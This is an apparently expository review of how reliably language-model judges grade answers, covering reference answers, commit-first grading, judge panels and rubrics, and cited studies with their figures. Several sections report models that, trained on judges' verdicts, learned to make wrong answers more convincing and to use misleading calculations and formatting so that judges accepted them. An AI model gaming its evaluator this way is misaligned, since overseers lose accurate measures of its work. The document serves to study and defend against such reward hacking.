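JudgeBench's format is relatively easy because the judge knows that exactly one of the two answers is correct. In Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' tests, judges graded single proofs without a reference, and the best had a balanced accuracy of about 86%. The JudgeBench questions have also been public for some time, so newer models may have seen the answers in training. On 400 correctness pairs from another benchmark, PPE, GPT-6 Astra scored 88.2%.

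A more basic problem is that evaluators don't keep using the same questions. Tan and colleagues chose questions at the limit of what GPT-4o could answer, and GPT-6 Astra can handle most of them. On a new set of questions that GPT-6 Astra gets right only some of the time, it would probably struggle to judge pairs of answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 64.3% of the pairs that GPT-4o wrote but only 44.8% of the pairs it wrote itself. The gap has mostly closed for questions that were hard in 2024, but a benchmark meant to challenge the newest models will contain many questions whose answers those models can't reliably judge.

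Weaker judges still benefit from a reference. Subramanian tested 14 judges that, like Jev, write no text. Their JudgeBench scores ranged from 66.6% to 84.6% without a reference, and from 82.0% to 93.4% with a short reference answer that GPT-5.6 wrote. With the reference, 11 of the 14 were statistically indistinguishable from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, which reasoned but had no reference. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* reports a similar pattern for 11 open models on open-ended tasks. The smaller models gained the most, but even Qwen2.5-72B rose from 79.4% to 84.6%.

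References can also be worth using when the judge could grade without one, because the problem needs solving only once. In one of Subramanian's tests, the judge picked the best of 16 answers to the same question. GPT-5.6 with reasoning chose a correct answer 91.2% of the time, for about 8 cents per question. With a reference from GPT-5.6, Jev chose one 90.8% of the time, and the reference and 16 calls to Jev together cost about half a cent. This works only if the model that writes the reference can solve the problem, and the same limit applies when a judge writes its own reference.

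### Answers that depend on records

Good scores on questions that a judge can work out don't carry over to facts that it can't look up. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 whether each of 200 long responses contained made-up claims, without giving it a source to check them against. Its average confidence was 96%, but it agreed with the human labels only 56.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same model had scored 90.9% on JudgeBench. Label errors may explain part of the difference, since the researchers found many mistakes in another part of the same dataset.

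*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (November 2026) gives a more controlled test. Han, Zhou and Yuan used 755 questions whose answers a program could compute from 45,441 records of perovskite solar cells, a newer alternative to silicon cells. The records came from the published literature. Some questions ask for one figure from one paper, while others ask for a count, a median or a trend across many papers.

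Six systems answered every question, for a total of 4,530 answers, all generated with Qwen3-14B. One system relied on memory, four searched the text of the papers in different ways, and one could also query the database. Overall, 20.4% of the answers were correct. Accuracy ranged from 4.2% for the system that relied on memory to 52.6% for the one that could query the database.

Three judges graded every answer under three conditions. In the first, the judge had the computed answer and the permitted margin of error. In the second, it had what the answering system had retrieved, up to eight passages of text and, for the database system, the queries and their results. In the third, it had only the question and the candidate answer. The last three columns are percentages.

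| Judge | What it had besides the question and answer | Cohen's kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference | 0.982 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 20.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 0.576 | 8.9 | 33.2 | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Nothing | 0.557 | 11.1 | 30.7 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Reference | 0.673 | 10.3 | 16.6 | 25.2 |
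| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 0.226 | 30.1 | 40.9 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Nothing | 0.087 | 45.7 | 41.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reference | 0.621 | 17.0 | 7.3 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 0.248 | 25.6 | 44.5 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Nothing | 0.112 | 58.0 | 22.4 | 62.1 |

Opus made almost no mistakes with the reference, but its kappa fell to 0.557 without it, and the retrieved material hardly helped. Documents improved grading a great deal in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, where a single document could settle the claim. Eight passages, however, aren't enough to determine the median efficiency of cells described in hundreds of papers. On questions about comparisons and trends, Opus had a kappa of 0.90 or more with a reference and 0.09 or less, close to chance, without one.

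Even on questions about a single paper, Opus accepted 35% of the wrong answers when given no supporting material and 30% when given the passages. A solar-cell paper typically reports many devices, including unimproved ones for comparison. If an answer gives an efficiency of 16.5%, the judge may be unable to tell whether that was the best cell in the paper or one of the others.

The retrieved-material row for Opus shows why a plausible overall score is poor evidence that a judge works. About 924 of the 4,530 answers were correct. Opus rejected roughly 307 of these and accepted roughly 321 wrong answers. Because these errors almost canceled out, it reported an accuracy of 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%, even though about a third of the answers it accepted were wrong. The errors also nearly canceled out for the database system alone, where Opus accepted 26% of the wrong answers and rejected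 24% of the correct ones but reported an accuracy of 52.2%, against a true 52.6%.

The smaller judges also ranked the systems badly without a reference. Both Qwen models put the system that relied on memory first, although it was by far the worst. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of that system's wrong answers and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%, so they must have reported its accuracy as at least 65% and 87%, when it was really 4.2%. This may be because Qwen3-14B had answered from memory, so each judge was grading guesses that it or a closely related model would have made. Without a reference, Opus ranked the systems much better than the Qwen models did, but it got the order exactly right only with one.

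Opus did worst on the system that queried the database. With only the question and the answer, it accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that searched text. Its grades put the database system's accuracy at 66.4% instead of 52.6%. This probably happened because a faulty query still returns a definite, plausible number. When Opus could see the queries, it detected that some calculated a mean instead of a median, and that others counted cells with three kinds of positive ion as having two. Access to the queries reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted to 26.0%, and access to the reference reduced it to 0.8%.

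The grouping of the answers may have contributed. Opus graded them in batches, and most batches contained answers from only one system. After a run of convincing answers from the database system, Opus may have become more likely to accept the next one.

### What the solar-cell study proves

The study shows that a judge with strong reasoning can still need a reference, but it offers little evidence about weak reasoning, because the questions were nearly impossible to answer from memory. The system that tried to do so got only 4.2% right, but it used Qwen3-14B, and Han, Zhou and Yuan don't report how many questions Opus could answer unaided. Their conclusion that evaluation in the physical sciences requires precomputed references is too broad, because many physics and chemistry questions can be answered by derivation.

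Capability did matter without the reference, where kappa was 0.557 for Opus and only 0.087 for Qwen3-14B. Opus presumably knows more about solar cells and is better at spotting implausible figures. Some of its agreement could also come from recognizing what a good system's answers look like. A judge that accepted every answer from the database system and rejected all the others would have a kappa of about 0.35 without checking anything. Opus could use such clues to identify many bad answers, but not to choose between two plausible numbers.

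The reference also gave the judge an interpretation of the question. The question alone doesn't settle whether "highest efficiency" includes cells tested under indoor light or cells that stack several layers. The judge with the reference was also told how close an answer had to be. Some of the disagreements without the reference may therefore be about definitions, and a more precise question might have prevented them.

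The 0.982 shows that Opus can match answers to the computed key, but it doesn't show that the key is always right, because the same key supplied the ground truth. The researchers found that six of the 755 answers relied on records with suspiciously high efficiencies, but leaving those questions out hardly changed the results. Opus may also have followed the reference so closely because it had no strong prior about these numbers, unlike the judges that overrode references in *Judging Against the Reference*.

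The researchers didn't test a judge that could query the database itself. A strong judge with that access could derive the answers, and might grade well without a reference. It would first have to write a correct query, though, and the database system, which used a much weaker model, got barely half of its answers right.

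## Whether the judge's own solution can replace the reference

A reference might help by supplying knowledge the judge lacks, or by preventing anchoring, in which a wrong candidate answer misleads a judge that could have solved the question. GPT-4, for example, could add up the book prices until it saw a wrong total, so anchoring caused that error. If most grading errors are like this, a judge's own solution should work as well as anyone else's, provided the judge reaches it without using the candidate answer. Earlier results are mixed. A reference that GPT-4 wrote for itself cut its failures on MT-Bench mathematics, but Krumdick and colleagues found that self-generated references mostly helped only on questions the judge could already answer.

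### Training a model on its own verdicts

Anchoring matters most in training, because a model that learns from a judge's verdicts produces more of whatever the judge accepts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (July 2026), Chenyu Zhou trained Qwen3-4B on its own reference-free verdicts on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged every answer itself. Zhou paired answers the model had accepted with answers it had rejected, and trained it to prefer the accepted ones. A program separately checked the model's final answers to 1,319 test questions against the true answers. The judge never saw the true answers and Zhou didn't use them in training, so this check measured whether the model was really improving. Zhou also made the model answer without reasoning at length, which limited its accuracy to about 21%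 and left many wrong answers for the judge to catch.

Training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, on average over three runs. True accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. By the end, the judge overstated the model's accuracy by about 74 percentage points. In longer runs of five rounds, the judge kept accepting about 90% of answers, and accuracy barely changed.

The size of this gap follows from the judge's two error rates. Let a be the model's true accuracy, FPR the judge's false positive rate and FNR its false negative rate. The judge accepts a share 1 − FNR of the correct answers and a share FPR of the wrong ones:

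pass rate = a × (1 − FNR) + (1 − a) × FPR

Subtracting a from both sides gives

gap = pass rate − a = (1 − a) × FPR − a × FNR

Before training, a was 0.209 and FPR was 0.651. The judge accepted 96.4% of correct answers, so FNR was 0.036:

gap = 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 ≈ 0.507

Adding back the accuracy of 0.209 gives a pass rate of 0.716, which is what Zhou measured. The judge therefore overstated accuracy by 51 points before any training, and training added another 23.

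The number of wrong answers barely changed during training, so training added those points by changing the wrong answers themselves. In one run, the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers before training and 90.6% afterward. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong, so length and messy formatting don't explain why the judge accepted them.

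To test whether the training method itself inflated the pass rate, Zhou ran a control that rewarded matching the true answer and kept everything else the same. The gap between the pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by about three points. When the judge's verdicts were the reward instead, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat, so the reward caused the inflation. But even perfect grading taught the model very little in this setup, so the flat accuracy is weak evidence that a judge's verdicts can't teach anything.

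The false positive rate can't exceed 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 − a. A model that is usually right leaves the judge few wrong answers to accept. When Zhou let the model reason, it answered 84% of questions correctly on a varied version of GSM8K, and the gap after training was only 9 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, accuracy was 89% and the judge slightly understated it. The 74-point gap thus depends on suppressing the model's reasoning. But large gaps also occur when a model reasons normally. Qwen3-1.7B solved about 30% of a set of recent programming problems this way, and as its own judge it overstated that figure by 27.5 points before any training.

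The inflation doesn't happen in every run, either. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both model and judge. In three of five runs, the pass rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86% with no significant change in accuracy, but in the other two it didn't rise.

### Why larger judges and panels still accepted the answers

Qwen3-4B might have learned to exploit its own weaknesses as a judge, in which case a different judge would catch the errors. Zhou gave the answers to judges that were not used in the training. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers each judge accepted in the run with the smallest rise.

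| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 43.8 | 55.2 |

The panel accepts an answer only if all three judges do, yet after training it still accepted 55% of wrong answers, or 65% on average over three runs. Llama alone accepted 57%, so adding two more judges made almost no difference.

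Zhou explains this by supposing that all the judges respond to how convincing an answer looks. An invented example shows why that weakens a panel. Suppose half of the wrong answers look convincing, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 30% of the rest. Each judge's false positive rate is then 60%. If their errors were unrelated, a panel that accepts an answer only when all three judges do would accept 0.6³, or about 22%, of the wrong answers. Instead it accepts 0.9³ of the convincing ones and 0.3³ of the rest, which averages about 38%. If training then makes every wrong answer convincing, the panel accepts 73%. Zhou proves that no voting rule avoids this, as long as every judge is more likely to accept a more convincing answer and an extra vote to accept never causes a rejection.

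The figures in the table fit this account, though shared errors are only part of it. Before training, the panel accepted 44% of wrong answers, far more than the 24% expected if the judges' errors were unrelated (the product of their three individual rates). After training, it accepted 55%, but unrelated errors would have produced 47%, because each judge was accepting so many wrong answers by then.

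Using the panel's verdict as the training reward raised the panel's false positive rate from 41% to 73%. The model had learned to produce answers that convinced judges in general, since Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to accepting 85%.

Judges share errors without any such training. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The study estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth from the number of judges k and the average correlation between their errors, φ:

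effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges count as nine if their errors are unrelated (φ = 0) and as one if their errors are identical (φ = 1). The measured φ was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 judges with unrelated errors, from 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391). Its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong on 9% of questions.

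Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included questions on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. But the estimate was also about two effective judges on a set of response pairs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten open models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

### Committing to an answer before grading

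Commit-first grading was the remedy that worked for Zhou. The judge still saw the candidate answer, but it had to write "My answer:" followed by its own answer before comparing the two, and could accept the candidate only if they matched. Zhou compared this with a prompt that told the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring, and to reject the answer if uncertain. On 128 test questions, Qwen3-4B accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers under the solve-it-yourself prompt and 1.2% when it had to commit first.

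There were only about 90 wrong answers among those 128 questions, so a false positive rate of 1.2% probably means that the judge accepted one of them. In a larger test, which gives firmer evidence, Zhou hid the candidate answers completely, had Qwen3-4B solve all 1,319 test questions, and accepted a candidate answer if it matched the model's. The false positive rate was again about 1%, and the method accepted 97% of the correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B also graded far better when it committed to its own answer first, with a false positive rate of 3.5%.

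The judges received no new information in any of these tests. Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of the problems, so a reference would have added little that it couldn't work out itself. On grade-school mathematics, then, a reference helps mainly by preventing anchoring. Zhou attributes the whole improvement to the judge committing to its own answer first, but different token limits may explain some of it. The ordinary judge had to return its scores and an explanation within 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problems first in the Gemma experiment could reason for up to 2,048.

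Qwen3-4B got 93% of the questions right as the judge but only 21% as the model in training, presumably because it could reason only as the judge. Zhou was in effect grading a weak model with a much stronger one. If both models could reason, their accuracies would be similar, and commit-first grading would have a smaller advantage.

Zhou also used these blind solutions for the training reward. The judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers over three runs, so the inflation disappeared. Accuracy stayed about the same, and it had changed only slightly with perfect grading.

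A judge that writes its own answer before grading still can't supply facts it doesn't know. Kumar and colleagues had a judge look for errors in answers that an AI system had based on retrieved passages. Without the passages, the judge found 71% of the errors when any one of several answers would do, but only 53% when the question demanded a complete answer. A judge that hasn't read the passages can't write a complete answer of its own to compare with the one it is grading.

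### The limit set by the judge's own accuracy

A short argument shows how well commit-first grading can work. Suppose the candidate answer is wrong, and the judge accepts it only if it exactly matches the judge's own answer. Then the judge can accept it only by having made the same mistake. Let s be the judge's solve accuracy on questions where the candidate answer is wrong, and m the share of the judge's own wrong answers there that match the candidate's:

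FPR = (1 − s) × m ≤ 1 − s

If a judge solves 93% of the problems correctly (s = 0.93) and accepts only answers that match its own, its false positive rate can't exceed 7%. The measured rate of 1.2% implies that a wrong solution matched the wrong answer being graded about one time in six (m ≈ 1/6). The judge with the solve-it-yourself prompt accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, ten times the limit, so it can't have been solving the problems independently and accepting only matches.

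The bound assumes that the candidate answer does not influence the answer the judge commits to. Hiding the candidate answer guarantees this. If the judge can see it, the evaluator has to assume the judge ignores it while solving.

The bound also depends on which questions are used to measure s. Suppose a judge solves 930 of 1,000 questions, and the candidate answer is wrong on 200. If 60 of the judge's 70 failures are among those 200, it solves only 70% of them, so the limit is 30% rather than the 7% implied by its overall accuracy. Hard questions tend to be hard for every model, so using a judge's overall accuracy will often make the limit look too low.

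Models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. If m were 0.6, a judge that solved half of the questions with wrong candidate answers would accept 30% of those answers. Wrong answers in mathematics probably match less often, because many more wrong answers are possible.

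A judge that relies on its own answers also rejects any correct answer to a question it got wrong. Kim and colleagues used the answers of leading models as the answer key for other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, particularly those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. The method can't show that a model is better than the judge, which is a serious drawback for testing new models.

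### Judges that commit to a wrong answer

The limit becomes visible on harder tasks. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, then had various judges pick the best program for each problem. When Qwen3-1.7B was its own judge, it approved nearly all of the programs it picked, but about 29% passed hidden tests, a gap of 58.8 points. Committing to its own solution first raised the gap to 63.7 points, because most of its solutions were wrong. For Qwen3-8B, which is better at programming, committing first cut the gap from 37.8 points to 22.7. Two correct programs can look different, so these judges couldn't rely on an exact match, and the bound doesn't strictly apply.

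Requiring the judge to write a complete program instead of just a sketch of the method gave nearly the same results. The 1.7B judge's gap rose to 66.4 points, and the 8B judge's was 23.1, so the 1.7B judge's problem wasn't that its sketches were too vague to compare.

A much stronger judge can fail in the same way. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Idil Gozel had Claude Sonnet 5 write Python programs and Claude Opus 4.8 judge them. A search produced 96 programs in batches of eight, with the two best-scoring programs from each batch serving as the starting point for the next. Half of each program's score came from tests that the search could use and half from the judge. Gozel used hidden tests to check which programs were correct.

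One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. The intervals (1, 2) and (2, 3) touch, so they should become (1, 3), while (1, 2) and (3, 4) should stay separate. Many programs wrongly merged the separate pair into (1, 4). Opus identified the faulty line in one of these programs, described what the line did and cited it as a reason for full marks. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 out of 1 while failing the hidden tests. When Opus had to commit to its own program first, no program that failed the hidden tests scored that high.

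On another task, reading durations written as text, committing first increased the number of programs that scored well but failed the hidden tests, from 37 to 50 in one run and from 41 to 75 in the other. Opus's own program accepted badly formed durations, so the search favored programs with the same fault. In one run, the final programs did exactly as well on the hidden tests as Opus's own.

As an easy precaution, Gozel proposes having the judge attempt each task a few times and running its solutions against hidden tests. Opus solved the interval task in one of three attempts and never solved the duration task. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved the interval task all three times, and as an ordinary judge it was misled by only 4 of 96 programs. Judging ability therefore depended more on the task than on model size.

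The precaution is less reliable than Gozel suggests, though. Committing first worked perfectly on the interval task even though Opus solved it only once in three attempts. Opus commits to one solution per run, and the one Gozel recorded happened to be right. If Opus had committed to a wrong solution, the method could have failed on this task too. The study is also small, with four tasks, only two of which the judge could have gotten wrong.

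*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested self-generated references more broadly, with 11 judges and 21 sets of questions. Each judge first answered the questions without seeing any candidate answers, and its answer then went into the grading prompt as the reference. The prompt doesn't label the reference as the judge's own work, so it gives no particular reason to doubt it.

Suppose the question is how many apples Leo has if he starts with 20, gives away half, buys 12 and uses 5 in a pie. The answer is 17. A judge that leaves out the pie would get 22 and, using that as its reference, might reject 17 and accept 22. Lin and colleagues call this error propagation. On MMLU-Pro, self-generated references improved grading only for judges that could answer more than about half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to vary between datasets.

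Lin and colleagues also measured the correlation between a judge's success at answering a question and its success at grading someone else's answer to it, after adjusting for whether that answer was correct. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 judge-dataset combinations without the self-generated reference, and above 0.5 in 22 of them with it. The researchers consider the stronger correlation an advantage because an evaluator can then choose a judge by how accurately it answers questions. But a stronger correlation isn't the same as better grading, and it also means that a judge's mistakes in answering carry over into its verdicts more reliably.

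### When a model does improve on its own grades

Zhou's results seem to contradict *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), which reports that a model can improve by training on its own verdicts. Simonds and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 2, 3, 5 and 7 can reach 19 with 7 × 3 − 2. A fixed copy of the model judged the answers without references. With the best grading prompt, performance rose by about 20%, roughly as much as when a program did the grading.

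The result depended heavily on the judge's prompt. With the other three prompts the researchers tried, the model learned to use misleading calculations and formatting to get wrong answers accepted. The researchers had refined the prompts to reduce false positives, which they measured with a program that applied the rules, so ground truth helped produce the successful judge. They also gave the judge only the final answer, which removed one way for persuasive reasoning to influence it.

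Simonds and colleagues then trained the model on integration problems it had written itself. It scored 43% on an MIT integration contest, an improvement of 8% over the original model. GPT-4o scored 42%, but the contest has only 20 problems, so the one-point difference means little.

With GPT-4o as the judge, training raised a model's integration score from 50% to 67%, even though the model was already better at integration than GPT-4o. If GPT-4o had committed to its own answer first, it would have rejected correct answers to every problem it couldn't solve. The ordinary judge could do better because checking an integral is easier than finding one. It can differentiate the proposed answer and check whether the result matches the original function. Countdown answers are also easier to check than to find, since the judge only has to do the arithmetic and check which numbers the player used.

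Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, offer a theory of how accurate a judge has to be for training to work. They define J as the share of correct answers that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If p is the model's share of wrong answers, then under a common form of reinforcement learning it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

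where η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the rewards. Everything on the right apart from J and the minus sign is positive. If J is above 0, wrong answers become rarer, and grading errors only slow the process down. If J is below 0, wrong answers take over. The researchers confirmed the change at J = 0 by training a model on programming tasks with artificially corrupted grades.

On a simpler set of integration problems, the judge in Simonds and colleagues' study accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of correct ones, so J was about 0.8 and the theory predicts steady improvement. Zhou's judge started with a J of 0.313, which fell to 0.059 as the model's wrong answers became more convincing. Because J stayed above 0, the theory predicts slow improvement that nearly stops, which roughly fits the flat accuracy. But the theory assumes that all wrong answers are equally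 likely to pass, and the artificial errors used to test it had no pattern for a model to exploit. In Zhou's experiment, some wrong answers passed more easily than others, and training made those more common.

Other methods skip the judge and use the model's own solutions as the reference for training. The model answers a question many times, and the most common answer counts as correct. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show why this can't correct a mistake that the model usually makes. If p is now the probability that the model gives its most common answer, one full step of training changes it to

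p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β controls how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behavior. If e^(1/β) is 2, a probability of 40% becomes 57%, then 73%, then 84%. The formula is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Real training steps only go part of the way, but they move in the same direction.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with this method on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first it did as well on three sets of competition problems as a model trained with the true answers, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Adjusting the settings delayed the collapse to about 1,000 training steps but didn't prevent it. *Co-RL* (2026) also found that prolonged training on majority answers ends in collapse, and proposed training a varied group of models together. If those models share as many errors as the ones Kim and colleagues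 studied, the variety may help less than expected.

Training on 128 problems or fewer didn't cause a collapse. When He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong, training with those answers as references still improved the model's scores on other mathematics problems. An improvement after self-training therefore doesn't show that the model graded itself accurately.

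The one label-free method in their study that didn't collapse had the model check its own Countdown solutions. Two base models, which had no training in following instructions, gave less accurate verdicts for a time as they learned to exploit the check, then recovered. Qwen3-1.7B, which did have that training, went from solving just over 60% of puzzles to more than 80%, and the accuracy of its verdicts stayed steady with both checking prompts the researchers tried. Its base version improved with only one.

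## Whether a rubric can do the work of a reference on open-ended tasks

A judge that solves a mathematics problem itself at least has a definite answer to compare with the response. Open-ended tasks have no such answer, since two good replies to a patient with chest pain may hardly share a sentence. A rubric addresses this by splitting one large judgment into several small ones.

An example from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) concerns a 65 kg patient whose blood is dangerously acidic, with a base deficit of 40 mEq/L. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates the full correction as 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq, then recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting too quickly is risky. The table applies four of the rubric's seven criteria to an invented answer that calculates 780 mEq from the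 patient's data and recommends giving all of it within four hours.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula (base deficit × weight × 0.3) | 5 | Met | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | Not met | 0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | Not met | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 3 | Met | 3 |

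The score is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets, where c is 1 for a criterion that is met and 0 otherwise:

score = Σ (w × c) / Σ w = 8 / 17 ≈ 0.47

That is a high mark for an answer that recommends more than five times the right dose. In a weighted sum, points earned elsewhere can offset a fatal error. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, also has criteria with negative points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. Another option is to show the judge the whole rubric and have it give a single rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues trained models with both kinds of score and got better results from the single rating.

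### Criteria that state a fact and criteria that name a quality

A judge can apply the criterion about 150 mEq without medical knowledge, because it only has to look for that dose in the answer, as it would with a short reference answer. If the criterion were "recommends a safe dose", the judge would have to determine which doses are safe, and a judge that rated 780 mEq as safe would award the points to an answer recommending it. Grading with a rubric made up of "is accurate", "is complete" and "is safe" is therefore reference-free.

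Many rubrics mix criteria that state the correct answer with criteria that leave it to the judge. One of Gunjal and colleagues' chemistry rubrics requires the answer to state that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene, so the judge doesn't need to know this already. Another criterion requires an explanation of how "immulcifiers" (evidently emulsifiers, a slip copied from the question) change solubility, but it doesn't state the effect, so the judge has to know the chemistry. *ExecRubrics* (2026) likewise criticizes criteria such as "does not overstate certainty" for leaving the real decision to another judge.

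Some rubric criteria are easy to check even though they contain no facts about the subject. For example, once an expert has recognized that a good answer should include a question to the user about a missing interest rate, anyone can check whether an answer includes one.

Gunjal and colleagues also trained a model using the same generic rubric for every question, with items such as "response contains correct information". It did worse than models trained with rubrics written for each question. The researchers attribute this to requirements that the generic rubric missed, but leaving the judge to determine what was correct probably hurt too.

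When physicians have written the criteria, a judge can apply them about as well as another physician would. *Health-SCORE* (2026) cites HealthBench's check of GPT-4.1 as a judge on 60,896 examples. GPT-4.1 matched or beat the average physician's agreement with colleagues in five of seven themes and never ranked in the bottom third. The check doesn't show that the criteria are right or complete. Without a rubric, a standard judge in *LiveMedBench* (2026) gave scores that correlated with physicians' scores at only 0.26, which could be due to chance.

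### Reference solutions and marking schemes for proofs

Proof grading gives the cleanest comparison between a rubric and a reference, because researchers have tested the same judges with each alone, with both, and with neither. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) collected 435 model-written proofs of 145 competition problems. Experts scored each proof from 0 to 7, and six judges then scored them too. The table gives each judge's average distance from the expert score, in points, so lower is better.

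| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every judge more than the reference solution did. One scheme, for a problem about the roots of a polynomial, gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for arguing that two polynomials must both lack the same term, 2 for deducing that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row, and 2 for proving that this is impossible if all its roots are real and distinct. A proof that stops after the second step can earn at most 3 points. The reference solution contains the same steps but doesn't tell the judge how many points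 each is worth.

Adding the reference solution to the scheme made five of the six judges slightly less accurate, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. It also raised the average score each judge gave by 0.3 to 0.8 points. This helped o3, which had been too strict with the scheme alone, and mostly hurt judges that were already too generous.

The scheme's advantage is partly an artifact, because the experts had graded with the same schemes. To test this, the researchers gave o3 the reference solution with a newly written scheme. Its average error was 0.96 points with the experts' scheme, 1.16 or 1.20 with a new scheme, depending on which model wrote it, and 1.33 with the reference solution alone. A new scheme therefore still helped, but more than half of the benefit of the experts' scheme came from using the same scheme as the experts.

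Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from official solutions, so they are best seen as reference solutions with marks attached. Experts judged about 85% of the schemes to be reasonable and of high quality.

Without either aid, o3 mostly erred by being too generous, overrating the weakest proofs by 1.7 points on average. It gave one Putnam competition proof 7 points and called it essentially correct, but with both aids it found a false inequality in it and gave it 1 point. It also overrated proofs more when it couldn't solve the problem itself, as the exam-key argument predicts.

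A marking scheme compensated less for a judge's weakness here than a reference did on the finance questions, where a small judge with an expert reference outperformed GPT-4o without one. GPT-4o with a marking scheme was still less accurate than o3 with neither a scheme nor a reference. A criterion such as "proves the lemma" identifies the lemma but leaves the judge to decide whether its proof is valid. Weaker judges also needed stricter instructions. With both a scheme and a reference, o3 did best when it could give credit for other valid approaches, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did better when told to follow the scheme strictly.

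Turning references into criteria has a similar benefit in law. *GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of legal questions in which grading by criteria extracted from a reference answer correlated 0.78 with expert judgment, compared with 0.35 for a single overall score.

### Rubrics as a training signal

Gunjal and colleagues compared the same kinds of aid in training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then scored the resulting models on 1,000 other prompts using the physicians' rubrics.

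| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| No aid | 23.9 |
| Reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8 |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference | 35.9 |

A rubric that a model wrote from the prompt alone was as useful as a reference answer, which supports the view that a capable judge does not need a reference. Giving the model a reference while it wrote the rubric added four points. These rubrics' one-point lead over the physicians' rubrics could easily be chance, but it suggests that a model can write the rubric if the knowledge comes from a reliable source.

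These scores measure what the trained model learned, so they are only indirect evidence of the judge's accuracy. GPT-4o-mini also judged the final test, and a model that had learned in training to write answers it scores highly might keep some of that advantage.

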